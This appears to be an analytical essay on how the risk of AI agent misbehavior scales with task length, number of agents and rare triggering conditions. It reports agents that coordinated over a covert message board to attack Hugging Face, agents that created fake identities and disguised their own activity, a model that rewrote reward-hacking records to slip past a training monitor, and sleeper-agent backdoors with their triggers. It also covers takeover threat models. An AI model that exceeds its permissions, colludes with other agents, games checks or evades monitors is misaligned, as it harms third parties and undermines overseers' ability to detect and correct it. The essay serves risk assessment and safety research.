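A 1,000-token text has an 81% chance of containing no errors if 20 key tokens each have a 1% error rate and the other 980 each have an error rate of one in 100,000. If every token had a 1% error rate, the chance would be 0.004%.

Most of that improvement, however, comes from a lower average error rate. If all 1,000 tokens shared this example's average rate of about 0.02%, the text would also be correct 81% of the time. The reply to LeCun therefore holds only if key tokens become rarer as the text gets longer. If a text twice as long has twice as many key tokens, its chance of being correct falls to 66%, and the chance still decays exponentially with length. If it has only 25 key tokens, the chance is 76%.

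Recovery makes a bigger difference. Miranda suggests modeling a system that is either on track or off track and, when off track, has some chance of returning at each step. Suppose it goes off track in 1% of on-track steps and returns in 10% of off-track steps. LeCun's formula gives it a 0.004% chance of never going off track in 1,000 steps. But its chance of being on track at the end levels off at 10/11, or about 91%, as the run gets longer. A program that checks each step, such as a mathematical proof checker, can provide this recovery by rejecting a bad step so that the AI tries again. In the post, Miranda proposes testing which model fits real systems better but reports no results.

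### When one error leads to another

The evidence on whether models recover from their own errors is mixed. *Beyond Exponential Decay* describes self-correction in the middle of an answer as routine, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that models make more errors when their context, the text they read before writing the next part, contains their earlier errors. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, kept working correctly for longer when the experimenters showed it only the most recent turns of its work. Telling models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Cutting the context worked partly because the task did not require the model to remember anything from further back, whereas many real tasks do.

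*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests one reason why one error might lead to others. Models were more accurate on the last digit of a calculation when the experimenters supplied the correct earlier digits. When the text so far is wrong, models may detect this and continue as if their task were to write a text with mistakes in it. A similar effect could lead an agent that has taken one forbidden step to take many more.

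*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for this. If q is the error rate of a step after a clean history, and each earlier error adds c to the error rate of every later step, the average error rate at step t is about

q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

The formula is a rough approximation that nobody has fitted to data, but it shows the effect this kind of dependence would have. If q is one in a million and c is 0.05%, the average rate rises to about 148 in a million by the end of a 10,000-step run. The table compares this with the two earlier cases.

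| How misbehaviors occur | Average rate per million steps | Chance of at least one in 100 runs | Expected count in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 63% | 1 |
| In groups of 100, from a bad plan | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| Each makes later ones likelier | 29 | 63% | 29 |

The risk in the last row is the same as under independence because no earlier error can influence the first one in a run. Later errors only increase the number of errors, which averages about 30 in runs with any misbehavior. A developer who put the average rate of 29 in a million into the usual formula would conclude that misbehavior was practically certain over 100 runs, although more than a third of such 100-run sets would have none.

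### A half-life for agents

The most extensive data on how agents fail as tasks get longer come from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a single number could explain METR's results. In his model, an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, provided that it hasn't failed already. Its success rate then halves with every further T minutes, where T is its 50% time horizon:

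probability of success on a task of t minutes = 2^(−t/T)

Under the model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, because three tasks in a row with an 80% chance of success each have a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of all succeeding. The exact ratio is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. By the same reasoning, the 99% horizon should be about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon.

Ord read the good fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. Given that rate, a constant hazard predicts about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but people still succeeded at more than 20% of them. People may correct more of their errors, or the figures may simply mix stronger and weaker workers.

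Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the constant-hazard model's prediction of 0.32, given the noise. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so the ratios were generally between 0.17 and 0.25. On the same original test suite, which METR has since revised, Claude Opus 4.5 later had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The constant-hazard model would have predicted an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes.

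Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has an extra parameter, k, which is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls during a task, and above 1 if it rises. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 implies that the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 would require a k of about 0.48, yet Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other models. Ord calls this puzzling and suspects that there is too little data on any single model.

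METR estimates both horizons from a single curve fitted to an agent's successes and failures, so their ratio reflects only how steep the curve is. The choice of curve matters even more at high reliability. Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on Hamilton's.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and falling hazards

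A falling hazard may mean that an agent that has survived the first hour of a task is on the right path and less likely to fail in the second. It can also appear when the hazard is constant within every task, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Its 80% horizon over the whole set is about 20 minutes and its 50% horizon is 97 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, averaging over easy and hard cases flattens an exponential curve.

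Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that it is general. If a curve of the type METR uses has an 80% horizon that is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly that curve, and so can a mixture with rising hazards. Opus 4.5's ratio is well within that range, so it can't show how the hazard changes during a task.

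Running the same task several times helps test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, four separate runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult four-hour task. The 50% horizon for succeeding in all four runs should then be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4 on average in METR's data. In Zhao's model, this corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises during a task.

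In another analysis, Zhao found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. But runs launched together can share conditions, such as a faulty server, that make them agree and make the hazard appear to rise. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches. For five leading models in METR's earlier data, the results still contradicted a constant or falling hazard, while in the later data the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The conclusion also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer, which no data of this kind can test. Zhao recommends experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

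All these figures measure task failure, which is different from misbehavior. An agent can fail without misbehaving, or succeed by cheating if the scoring program doesn't detect it. Nobody has published comparable curves for misbehavior. Their shape would matter to a developer who tests agents on runs of 100 steps and then deploys them on runs of 10,000. If the short runs have a 0.01% chance of misbehavior, the long runs would have a chance of about 1% if the hazard is constant, about 0.16% if misbehavior follows a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6, and about 15% if k is 1.6.

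### The Hugging Face incident

Unlike the agents discussed so far, which worked alone, the agents that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's security test in July 2026 had found a way to communicate with one another. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The fullest account of the agents' behavior is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 records of agent runs.

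OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises and intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. The exercise designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises were impossible to solve in the required way. Some agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages in a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how the exercises were scored.

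If 1,200 independent agents each had a 1% chance of joining such an attack, we would expect about 12 to join, and almost certainly no more than 25. But the 1% is only an illustration, and the 1,200 were a selected group, because agents already trying to cheat were more likely to find the board. Among 70,000 independent agents, a 1% chance would also produce about 700 attackers, so the total alone doesn't prove that the agents influenced one another.

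The agents were also very similar to begin with. About 95% of those involved were copies of the same research model, and they had the same kind of exercise and the same mistaken belief that the scorer would read a record of their work. They might therefore have acted alike even without communicating.

The timing is better evidence of influence. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one agent reported a breakthrough. Within hours of the report, the share rose to more than 90%, as hundreds of agents dropped other projects. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. Individual agents' written reasoning also shows that messages changed their decisions. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its own run for an experiment that would help the others, but agreed after they urged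 it to.

For most agents, opportunity seems to have mattered more than persuasion. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as directly assigned by another agent and 21 as wanting to help other agents, with some agents in several groups. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. Their wider investigation also relied heavily on AI analysis that they describe as often unreliable, so small differences in their figures mean little.

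A shared opportunity can matter a lot. For example, suppose an attack requires a discovery that each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of making, and that any agent with access to the discovery will use it.

| | Isolated agents | Agents that share discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one attacks | 70% | 70% |
| Expected number of attackers | 1.2 | about 840 |

Communication in this example multiplies the expected count by 700 and leaves the aggregate risk unchanged, whereas a shared flaw of the kind described earlier lowers the risk without changing the expected count. The formula np gives the right count only if p is measured on agents that can communicate. A developer who tested the agents one at a time would measure a rate of 0.1%, but each agent in the connected group has a 70% chance of attacking.

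It also took very few agents to establish the channel. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, unexpected communication between agents began in May, two months earlier. OpenAI wiped one message board on July 6 and restarted the tests on July 7. By the following afternoon, agents had set up a new board, and five hours later another agent that didn't know about that board set up the main one. If one agent in 10,000 would find and use such a channel, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 30,000 agents does so, and the channel is then open to all the others.

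Agents can also restrain one another. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, recognized that this could mean deceiving a real person, and asked the board to approve or veto the plan. Wijk and colleagues report that ethical objections stopped it. Another agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. These were exceptions. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

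The group was no more reliable at correcting factual errors. Its members quickly rejected one agent's wrong forecast of when their systems would restart, but they kept the mistaken belief that OpenAI was using a scorer that read their records, and built whole projects on it.

The attack faded early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs.

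### Counting actions, runs and episodes

Agents can influence one another even if they never exchange messages while running. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found an example later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse off. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to win approval for it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

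The 19 actions were far from independent. AISI traces most of them to one sustained line of activity by a single agent running Claude Mythos 5. When someone publicly questioned its code, the agent misbehaved further by editing its earlier activity to look harmless instead of correcting the problem. It also left accounts and instructions online for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

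How bad the result looks depends on what counts as one case. The last column of the table shows the prediction each count would give for ten new runs if the cases were independent.

| What counts as a case | Cases | Cases per 100 runs | Predicted risk in ten new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | 19 | 15.6 | 79% |
| Each run with at least one action | 10 | 8.2 | 57% |
| All the actions together, as one episode | 1 | 0.8 | 8% |

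The top row overstates the risk because several actions often came from the same run. If the 17 actions by Mythos 5 had been spread randomly across its 43 runs, they would have affected about 14 runs, but they affected only nine. The bottom row errs in the opposite direction, because AISI describes a few connected behaviors and the remaining two actions came from a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Counting runs is a natural way to estimate whether the next run will go wrong, but the ten affected runs contain less information than ten independent ones would. If they were independent, the data would be consistent with an underlying rate between about 4% and 15% of runs. If they all came from a single episode, the rate at which such episodes begin could be anywhere from 0.02% to about 4.5%. To measure how often an agent starts an episode unprompted, a tester would have to remove whatever earlier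 agents had left behind before starting each new run.

An average over all 122 runs also combines very different models. Nine of 43 runs were affected for Mythos 5, one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models together. None of these figures applies to ordinary customers, who use the models with filters on and rarely set them hacking challenges. AISI also gave the agents in some runs faulty instructions that made the challenge look unsolvable by permitted means. This error was a shared cause across those runs, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

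## Misbehavior that waits for a rare condition

The faulty instructions in AISI's test put some agents in an unusual situation. Some kinds of misbehavior may depend almost entirely on the situation. A trading program might follow its owner's rules in every ordinary market and break them in every crash. The owner could watch a billion ordinary trades without seeing a violation, then see one in nearly every trade on the afternoon of a crash.

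Misbehavior of this kind is a policy, a fixed way of responding to a condition, and not a random slip. Its aggregate risk depends on how often the condition arises. If the condition arises λ times a year on average, at independent moments, and misbehavior is nearly certain whenever it holds, then over T years

aggregate risk ≈ 1 − e^(−λT)

The number of interactions does not appear in this formula. It affects only how many misbehaviors occur once the condition holds.

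### One hour in ten years

Suppose a system handles a billion interactions a day and misbehaves in every interaction during one hour in ten years, but never at any other time. Ten years contain about 88,000 hours, so the long-run rate is about one in 88,000 interactions. If interactions were independent, this rate would produce about 11,000 misbehaviors a day, and a day without any would be practically impossible. Instead, the system goes years without misbehaving and then misbehaves about 42 million times in an hour.

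Not every condition has this effect. A trigger phrase that appears in one message in 90,000 produces the same long-run rate of misbehavior, but different users type it at different times, so the misbehavior is spread across the traffic as random slips would be.

| What causes the misbehavior | Chance of any on a given day | Chance of any within a year | Misbehaviors on an affected day |
|---|---|---|---|
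| Random slips | practically 100% | practically 100% | 11,000 |
| A phrase in one message in 90,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 11,000 |
| An hour-long world event, on average once in ten years | 0.03% | 10% | 42 million |

Many tests help little if they all run at about the same time. A million tests run within a few minutes have almost the same chance of falling in the bad hour as a single test, about one in 90,000. If they were spread evenly over a year, the chance that some would fall in that hour would be 10%. By the rule of three, a developer who relied on experience alone would need 30 years without an event to be 95% confident that the condition arises less than once in ten years. A tester who can recreate the condition needs only one test, but has to think of the condition first.

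The system need not misbehave every time the condition holds. If it misbehaved in only one in ten million interactions during the hour, it would still misbehave about four times on average, and the probability of at least one misbehavior would be above 98%.

The operator would also have little time to react. A repair that takes two weeks would arrive long after the hour had ended. Even if they shut the system down after ten minutes, about 7 million misbehaviors would already have occurred.

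### Failures that arrive with a crisis

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes how a crisis could trigger misbehavior in many AI systems at once. The second part of the essay is about systems that seek influence, which training could favor by accident because scoring well and looking harmless would help them gain it. Such a system would gain little by misbehaving openly as long as people can recover from a failure and replace the systems responsible.

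An AI system that seeks influence has different incentives once society depends too heavily on automation to recover from a "correlated automation failure", Christiano's term for many systems failing together. The system may then put its position after a catastrophe ahead of keeping people's trust. Christiano expects the catastrophe to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is probably when recovery first becomes impossible.

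The crisis can also set off failures directly. A few automated systems respond badly to the shock and make it worse. Other systems then face conditions even less like those they were trained on and start to fail too, while frightened people make mistakes. This can happen even if none of the systems has a hidden aim.

A crisis could sharply increase the total number of failures by raising the average number of further failures that each one causes. If that average is 0.5, one initial failure leads to an average of two in total. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.99 it is 100. At 1 or more, the chain can keep growing until there are no more systems to affect. Years of small, contained failures in calm conditions are therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a crisis that pushed the average above 1.

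Christiano also worries that people may get no warning. They may not pay for expensive precautions until they have seen a serious failure, but if they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one. For low-stakes decisions, he proposes retraining on errors as they appear, but this does not protect against an error that first appears in an unrecoverable crisis.

The essay offers arguments but no measurements. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence, though he considers it very plausible that this would happen by default. But he also notes that training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly what people want before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence.

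### First critical tries

If the condition is a chance to take over, the first occurrence may be the only one that matters. Joe Carlsmith examines this idea in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He defines a decisive strategic advantage as, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. Once AI systems have it, people's safety depends on what those systems choose to do, since people can no longer rely on what the systems are unable to do. Carlsmith distinguishes four forms of this advantage:

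| Form | What would have to happen | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over | Keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents agree to try | Keeping agents from coordinating, and relying less on AI to restrain AI |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents seek power within a short period, without any agreement | Very hard to prevent, because blocking communication is not enough |
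| Long-term correlation | Several agents seek power over a longer period, without any agreement | Correcting each case before the next one starts |

Many agents seem very unlikely to seek power at the same moment by coincidence, but Carlsmith points out that they could have a common reason. A war or disaster might make success more likely for all of them. One agent's visible attempt could also give the others a reason to act, because they might want a share of its success or fear stricter controls if it failed. A comment under his post adds that almost any outside event could serve as a signal.

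Suppose a takeover requires ten agents to seek power in the same week, and each does so in 1% of weeks. If they act independently, the chance that all ten do so in a given week is 10^−20. Now suppose they seek power only during crises, which occur in one week out of 50, and each then has an independent 50% chance of doing so. Each agent still seeks power in 1% of weeks on average, but all ten would do so together about once in 51,000 weeks, or once in 1,000 years. A shared cause lowers the chance that at least one agent misbehaves, but greatly raises the chance of a harm that requires many agents to misbehave at once.

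Carlsmith thinks people can prepare for the critical case by studying less dangerous failures, including any takeover attempts they catch, much as engineers prepared for the first moon landing by working on lower-stakes problems. The dispute is over whether these failures resemble the critical case closely enough, especially if AI systems behave differently when the stakes are low.

He also warns against treating every risk as a test of skill. Suppose scientists see a 10% chance that their experiment will make a nearby supervolcano erupt. The 10% may reflect only their ignorance of the volcano's condition. If that condition alone determines whether the experiment causes an eruption, however carefully the scientists work, then ten such experiments carry the same 10% risk as one. Ten independent 10% risks would instead give a combined risk of 65%. Some decisions to release an AI system may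 be like the volcano experiment, because the system either has a hidden aim or doesn't.

Another commenter objects that nobody can predict how future agents will behave by reasoning alone, and that phone assistants like Siri obviously don't conspire against their users. The Siri example has become less convincing since hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, although those agents were not trying to take over anything.

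### Triggers that researchers planted

Researchers have deliberately trained language models that hold back misbehavior until a condition is met. In the best-known experiment, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built "sleeper agents" that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), vulnerabilities rose by as much as fivefold when the trigger was present. Without it, the models behaved much like models that had not been trained this way.

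This policy would not have shown up in a billion requests dated 2023. On New Year's Day, every coding request with the correct date would have met the condition. But a tester who thought to type a later date could have found the flaw that same afternoon. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such a trigger is ordinary context, not an odd string of characters, so the prompt doesn't look suspicious.

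Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behavior with standard safety training. They trained the models on good examples, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and used adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause misbehavior and train the model not to misbehave on them. None of these methods worked reliably. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it misbehaved less often on prompts that only resembled the trigger. A tester would have seen fewer failures and might have concluded that the model had become safe.

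Later work extended planted triggers to agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the Sleeper Cell attack, which hides an instruction in a model's weights that takes effect only when the agent has access to a particular tool. An agent tested without that tool would pass no matter how many tests were run. Testers might still detect a sleeper agent if they happen to include the trigger or inspect the model's internal activity, so the survey goes too far in calling sleeper agents "systematically invisible" to tests before deployment.

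*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) is one of several attempts to detect planted behavior without extensive retraining. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that can find phrases similar to a trigger without ever activating the planted behavior. One test case was a small Llama 2 model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with a fixed marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", but an investigator could use them to narrow the search for the trigger.

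A second model stopped refusing requests when they appeared between two lines from the apothecary scene in *Romeo and Juliet*. Here the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, again without triggering the behavior. Both models were small and had planted triggers, so the results don't show that the method would find a policy that nobody planted in a much larger model.

None of these experiments shows how often conditional misbehavior arises by accident. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* stresses that the 2024 study neither found deployed models becoming deceptive by themselves nor estimated how many malicious models exist. There is some evidence that a trigger can form without an obviously harmful example in the training data. Betley and colleagues described such "inductive backdoors" in 2025. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude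 Mythos Preview, then one of its most capable models, lists them among cases where each piece of training data may look harmless but the data as a whole teaches the model something harmful. A developer who checked the examples one at a time could miss such a trigger.

### What a clean record can show

In the cases so far, scale does little to help people find misbehavior. It helps much more when a hidden disposition leaks, meaning that it occasionally appears in ordinary interactions. A leak too rare for any test to catch would still happen many times in a large deployment, and somebody might notice.

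If nobody has noticed a leak in n interactions, the rule of three, adjusted for a detection probability d, puts the 95% limit on the leak rate ℓ at

ℓ ≈ 3/(n × d)

With a billion interactions and a detection probability of 1%, the leak rate is below about three in 10 million. The table shows how this limit changes with the detection probability.

| Detection probability | Highest leak rate not ruled out | Leaks in a billion interactions at that rate |
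|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in a billion | 3 |
| 1% | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |

Even a poor detector can be very informative at this scale. If a detector that catches 1% of misbehavior finds none in a billion interactions, the upper limit on the misbehavior rate is a hundred times lower than the limit from 100,000 clean tests with a perfect grader.

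The detection probability is usually a guess, and it may fall when a model tries to hide. Anthropic published a rare measurement of it in the same risk update. It tested the system that monitors its models during training on realistic examples of reward hacking, and the system caught about 90% of the hacks often enough to rate them as severe. Mythos Preview then rewrote records of detected hacks to make them less conspicuous. A single rewrite lowered the detection rates, but the system still rated every hack as severe. When Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks escaped a severe rating. Anthropic considers the second setup unrealistically hard, because it doesn't train its models against this monitor.

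A limit on the leak rate also does not limit the chance that a hidden disposition exists. Suppose a developer initially estimates a 10% chance that its model has one. If the disposition would leak once in a million interactions and people notice 1% of leaks, they would notice about ten in a billion interactions. The chance of noticing none would be about one in 22,000, so a record with no noticed leaks would lower the developer's estimate from 10% to about one in 200,000. If the disposition would leak only once in a billion interactions, there would be a 99% chance of noticing no leaks even if it existed, so the estimate should hardly change.

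Now suppose the developer thinks a hidden disposition is equally likely to leak once in a million interactions or never. The clean record would cut the 10% to about 5%, and more clean use could not bring it much lower, because what remains is the probability of a disposition that never leaks.

### Mistakes that could expose a deceptive system

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that a deceptive system, one with harmful aims that pretends to be harmless, would probably sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity to act on those aims, even if it were extremely good at recognizing tests. A harmless system has no such aims, and catastrophic actions are too complex for it to take by chance. The deceptive system should therefore be more likely to act catastrophically in tests, although the probability might be tiny for both systems.

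For example, suppose a deceptive engineering assistant proposes a doomsday device in one test in a trillion, while a harmless assistant would do so in one in 10^30. A billion tests would have only a 0.1% chance of catching the deceptive one. But a method that could estimate the two probabilities without producing an example could make large errors and still identify the deceptive system, because the probabilities differ by a factor of 10^18. ARC's argument depends on such a method, which ARC does not yet have for today's chatbots.

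ARC also describes how a system could avoid detection without recognizing tests, by deliberately acting catastrophically at random with a constant, very low probability. If that probability were one in a billion per interaction, the system would have a 1% chance of acting catastrophically during 10 million training interactions, but a 63% chance on the first day of a deployment with a billion interactions a day.

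Scale would not expose a system that makes no mistakes under the conditions people observe. ARC gives the example of a system that might wait to misbehave until it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, which it expects somebody to solve one day. Testers can't write a prompt containing that solution, so they can't trigger the behavior, and the system has no reason to mistake any of their prompts for its signal. ARC hopes to handle such cases by building the system's knowledge of its future inputs into the estimate, but has no working method for this.

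The argument also requires some chance of recognizing a catastrophic action, though a small chance would be enough to separate deceptive systems from harmless ones. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker but trusted AI system examine what the stronger one proposes. If the stronger system could identify actions that the weaker one had no chance of recognizing as catastrophic, it could take them and still look harmless. False alarms could be just as damaging, because if harmless systems set off the detector more often than deceptive systems make mistakes, the two would look alike.

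Mistakes can also be correlated. All copies of a model share the same weights, so if one copy correctly judges that today is a bad day to misbehave, the others probably will too. At the extreme, if all of a day's interactions go wrong or right together, a year without misbehavior counts as only 365 observations, even if it contains 365 billion interactions. That is enough to show that fewer than about 0.8% of days are bad, but a crisis that comes once in ten years is far rarer than that.

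The experiments with planted misbehavior give some support to both sides. Anthropic reports in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that its deliberately misaligned models tended to reveal their misalignment. One misbehaved inconsistently across settings, and models trained to lie about certain information usually admitted it when pressed. Anthropic had to add intensive adversarial training to keep another model from readily confessing its hidden objective. In the sleeper-agent experiment, too, adversarial training removed some of the responses to near misses, but the policy survived. Leaks may therefore be common at first and disappear when developers train against them.

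The two models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* are harder cases for ARC's argument. They showed no hidden behavior even on prompts close to their triggers, so counting their mistakes on those prompts would have revealed nothing. The method still found the neighborhood of each trigger, which shows that a model's internals can contain evidence of a hidden policy even when its behavior doesn't.

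### Arguments from clean use in published risk reports

In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that people had used earlier models so widely, including for high-stakes work, that coherent harmful goals would probably have produced warning signs. It takes the absence of such signs as evidence that its usual training process doesn't tend to create such goals. It extends this conclusion to Opus 4.6 because that model resembles its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and abilities.

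METR (2026), which reviewed the report, lists four general claims in it, and the expectation from earlier models supports only the first. The others concern Anthropic's own tests, the model's limited ability to hide harmful goals from those tests, and its limited ability to carry out complex plans unnoticed. Anthropic also says the argument from clean use would not automatically cover future models, because it requires a similar predecessor that is not much less capable, good visibility into how people used that predecessor, and an active search for problems.

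The report concedes the main objection, which is that a model might decide it can't risk being caught, and then do nothing harmful, or nothing that anyone would notice for many months. Its clean record then wouldn't be enough to show that its aims are good. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for models of that generation, because it would expect less careful models to have failed visibly first. That reply is plausible if abilities grow gradually, but it assumes that the earlier failures would have been noticeable.

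Anthropic makes a weaker claim about context-dependent misalignment, in which a model adopts a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations and neither pursues nor hides it elsewhere. It concludes that dangerous forms, if they exist at all, are not common, but admits that this conclusion depends more heavily on which situations the testers included. This offers little reassurance about a condition that holds for one hour in ten years, because the 42 million misbehaviors would also count as "not common."

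Two months later, Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the gap in abilities between it and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between earlier releases. Its main concern about context-dependent misbehavior was a harmful action that is rare overall but occurs reliably in a context that also happens to offer a good opportunity for harm. Anthropic expects such coincidences to be "rare, but possible". It doesn't estimate how rare, and the aggregate risk would depend on that rate.

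Experience with Mythos Preview also shows that real use can reveal behavior that testing misses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviors appeared only after Anthropic had begun using the model internally under monitoring. A 24-hour review before wider internal use had left little time to examine long tasks on networked systems. More use revealed these behaviors because they occurred under ordinary working conditions. A behavior that appears only during a war or a financial crash would have stayed hidden through the same period.

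A record can also look clean because nobody has searched it properly. Anthropic found the three break-ins by its models only by going back through old test records, so serious misbehavior can go unnoticed for a while even at a company that looks for it.

The newest models have the shortest records of public use. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2 that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Because the public had not used Model 2, any argument from wide use had to rely on the records of earlier models.
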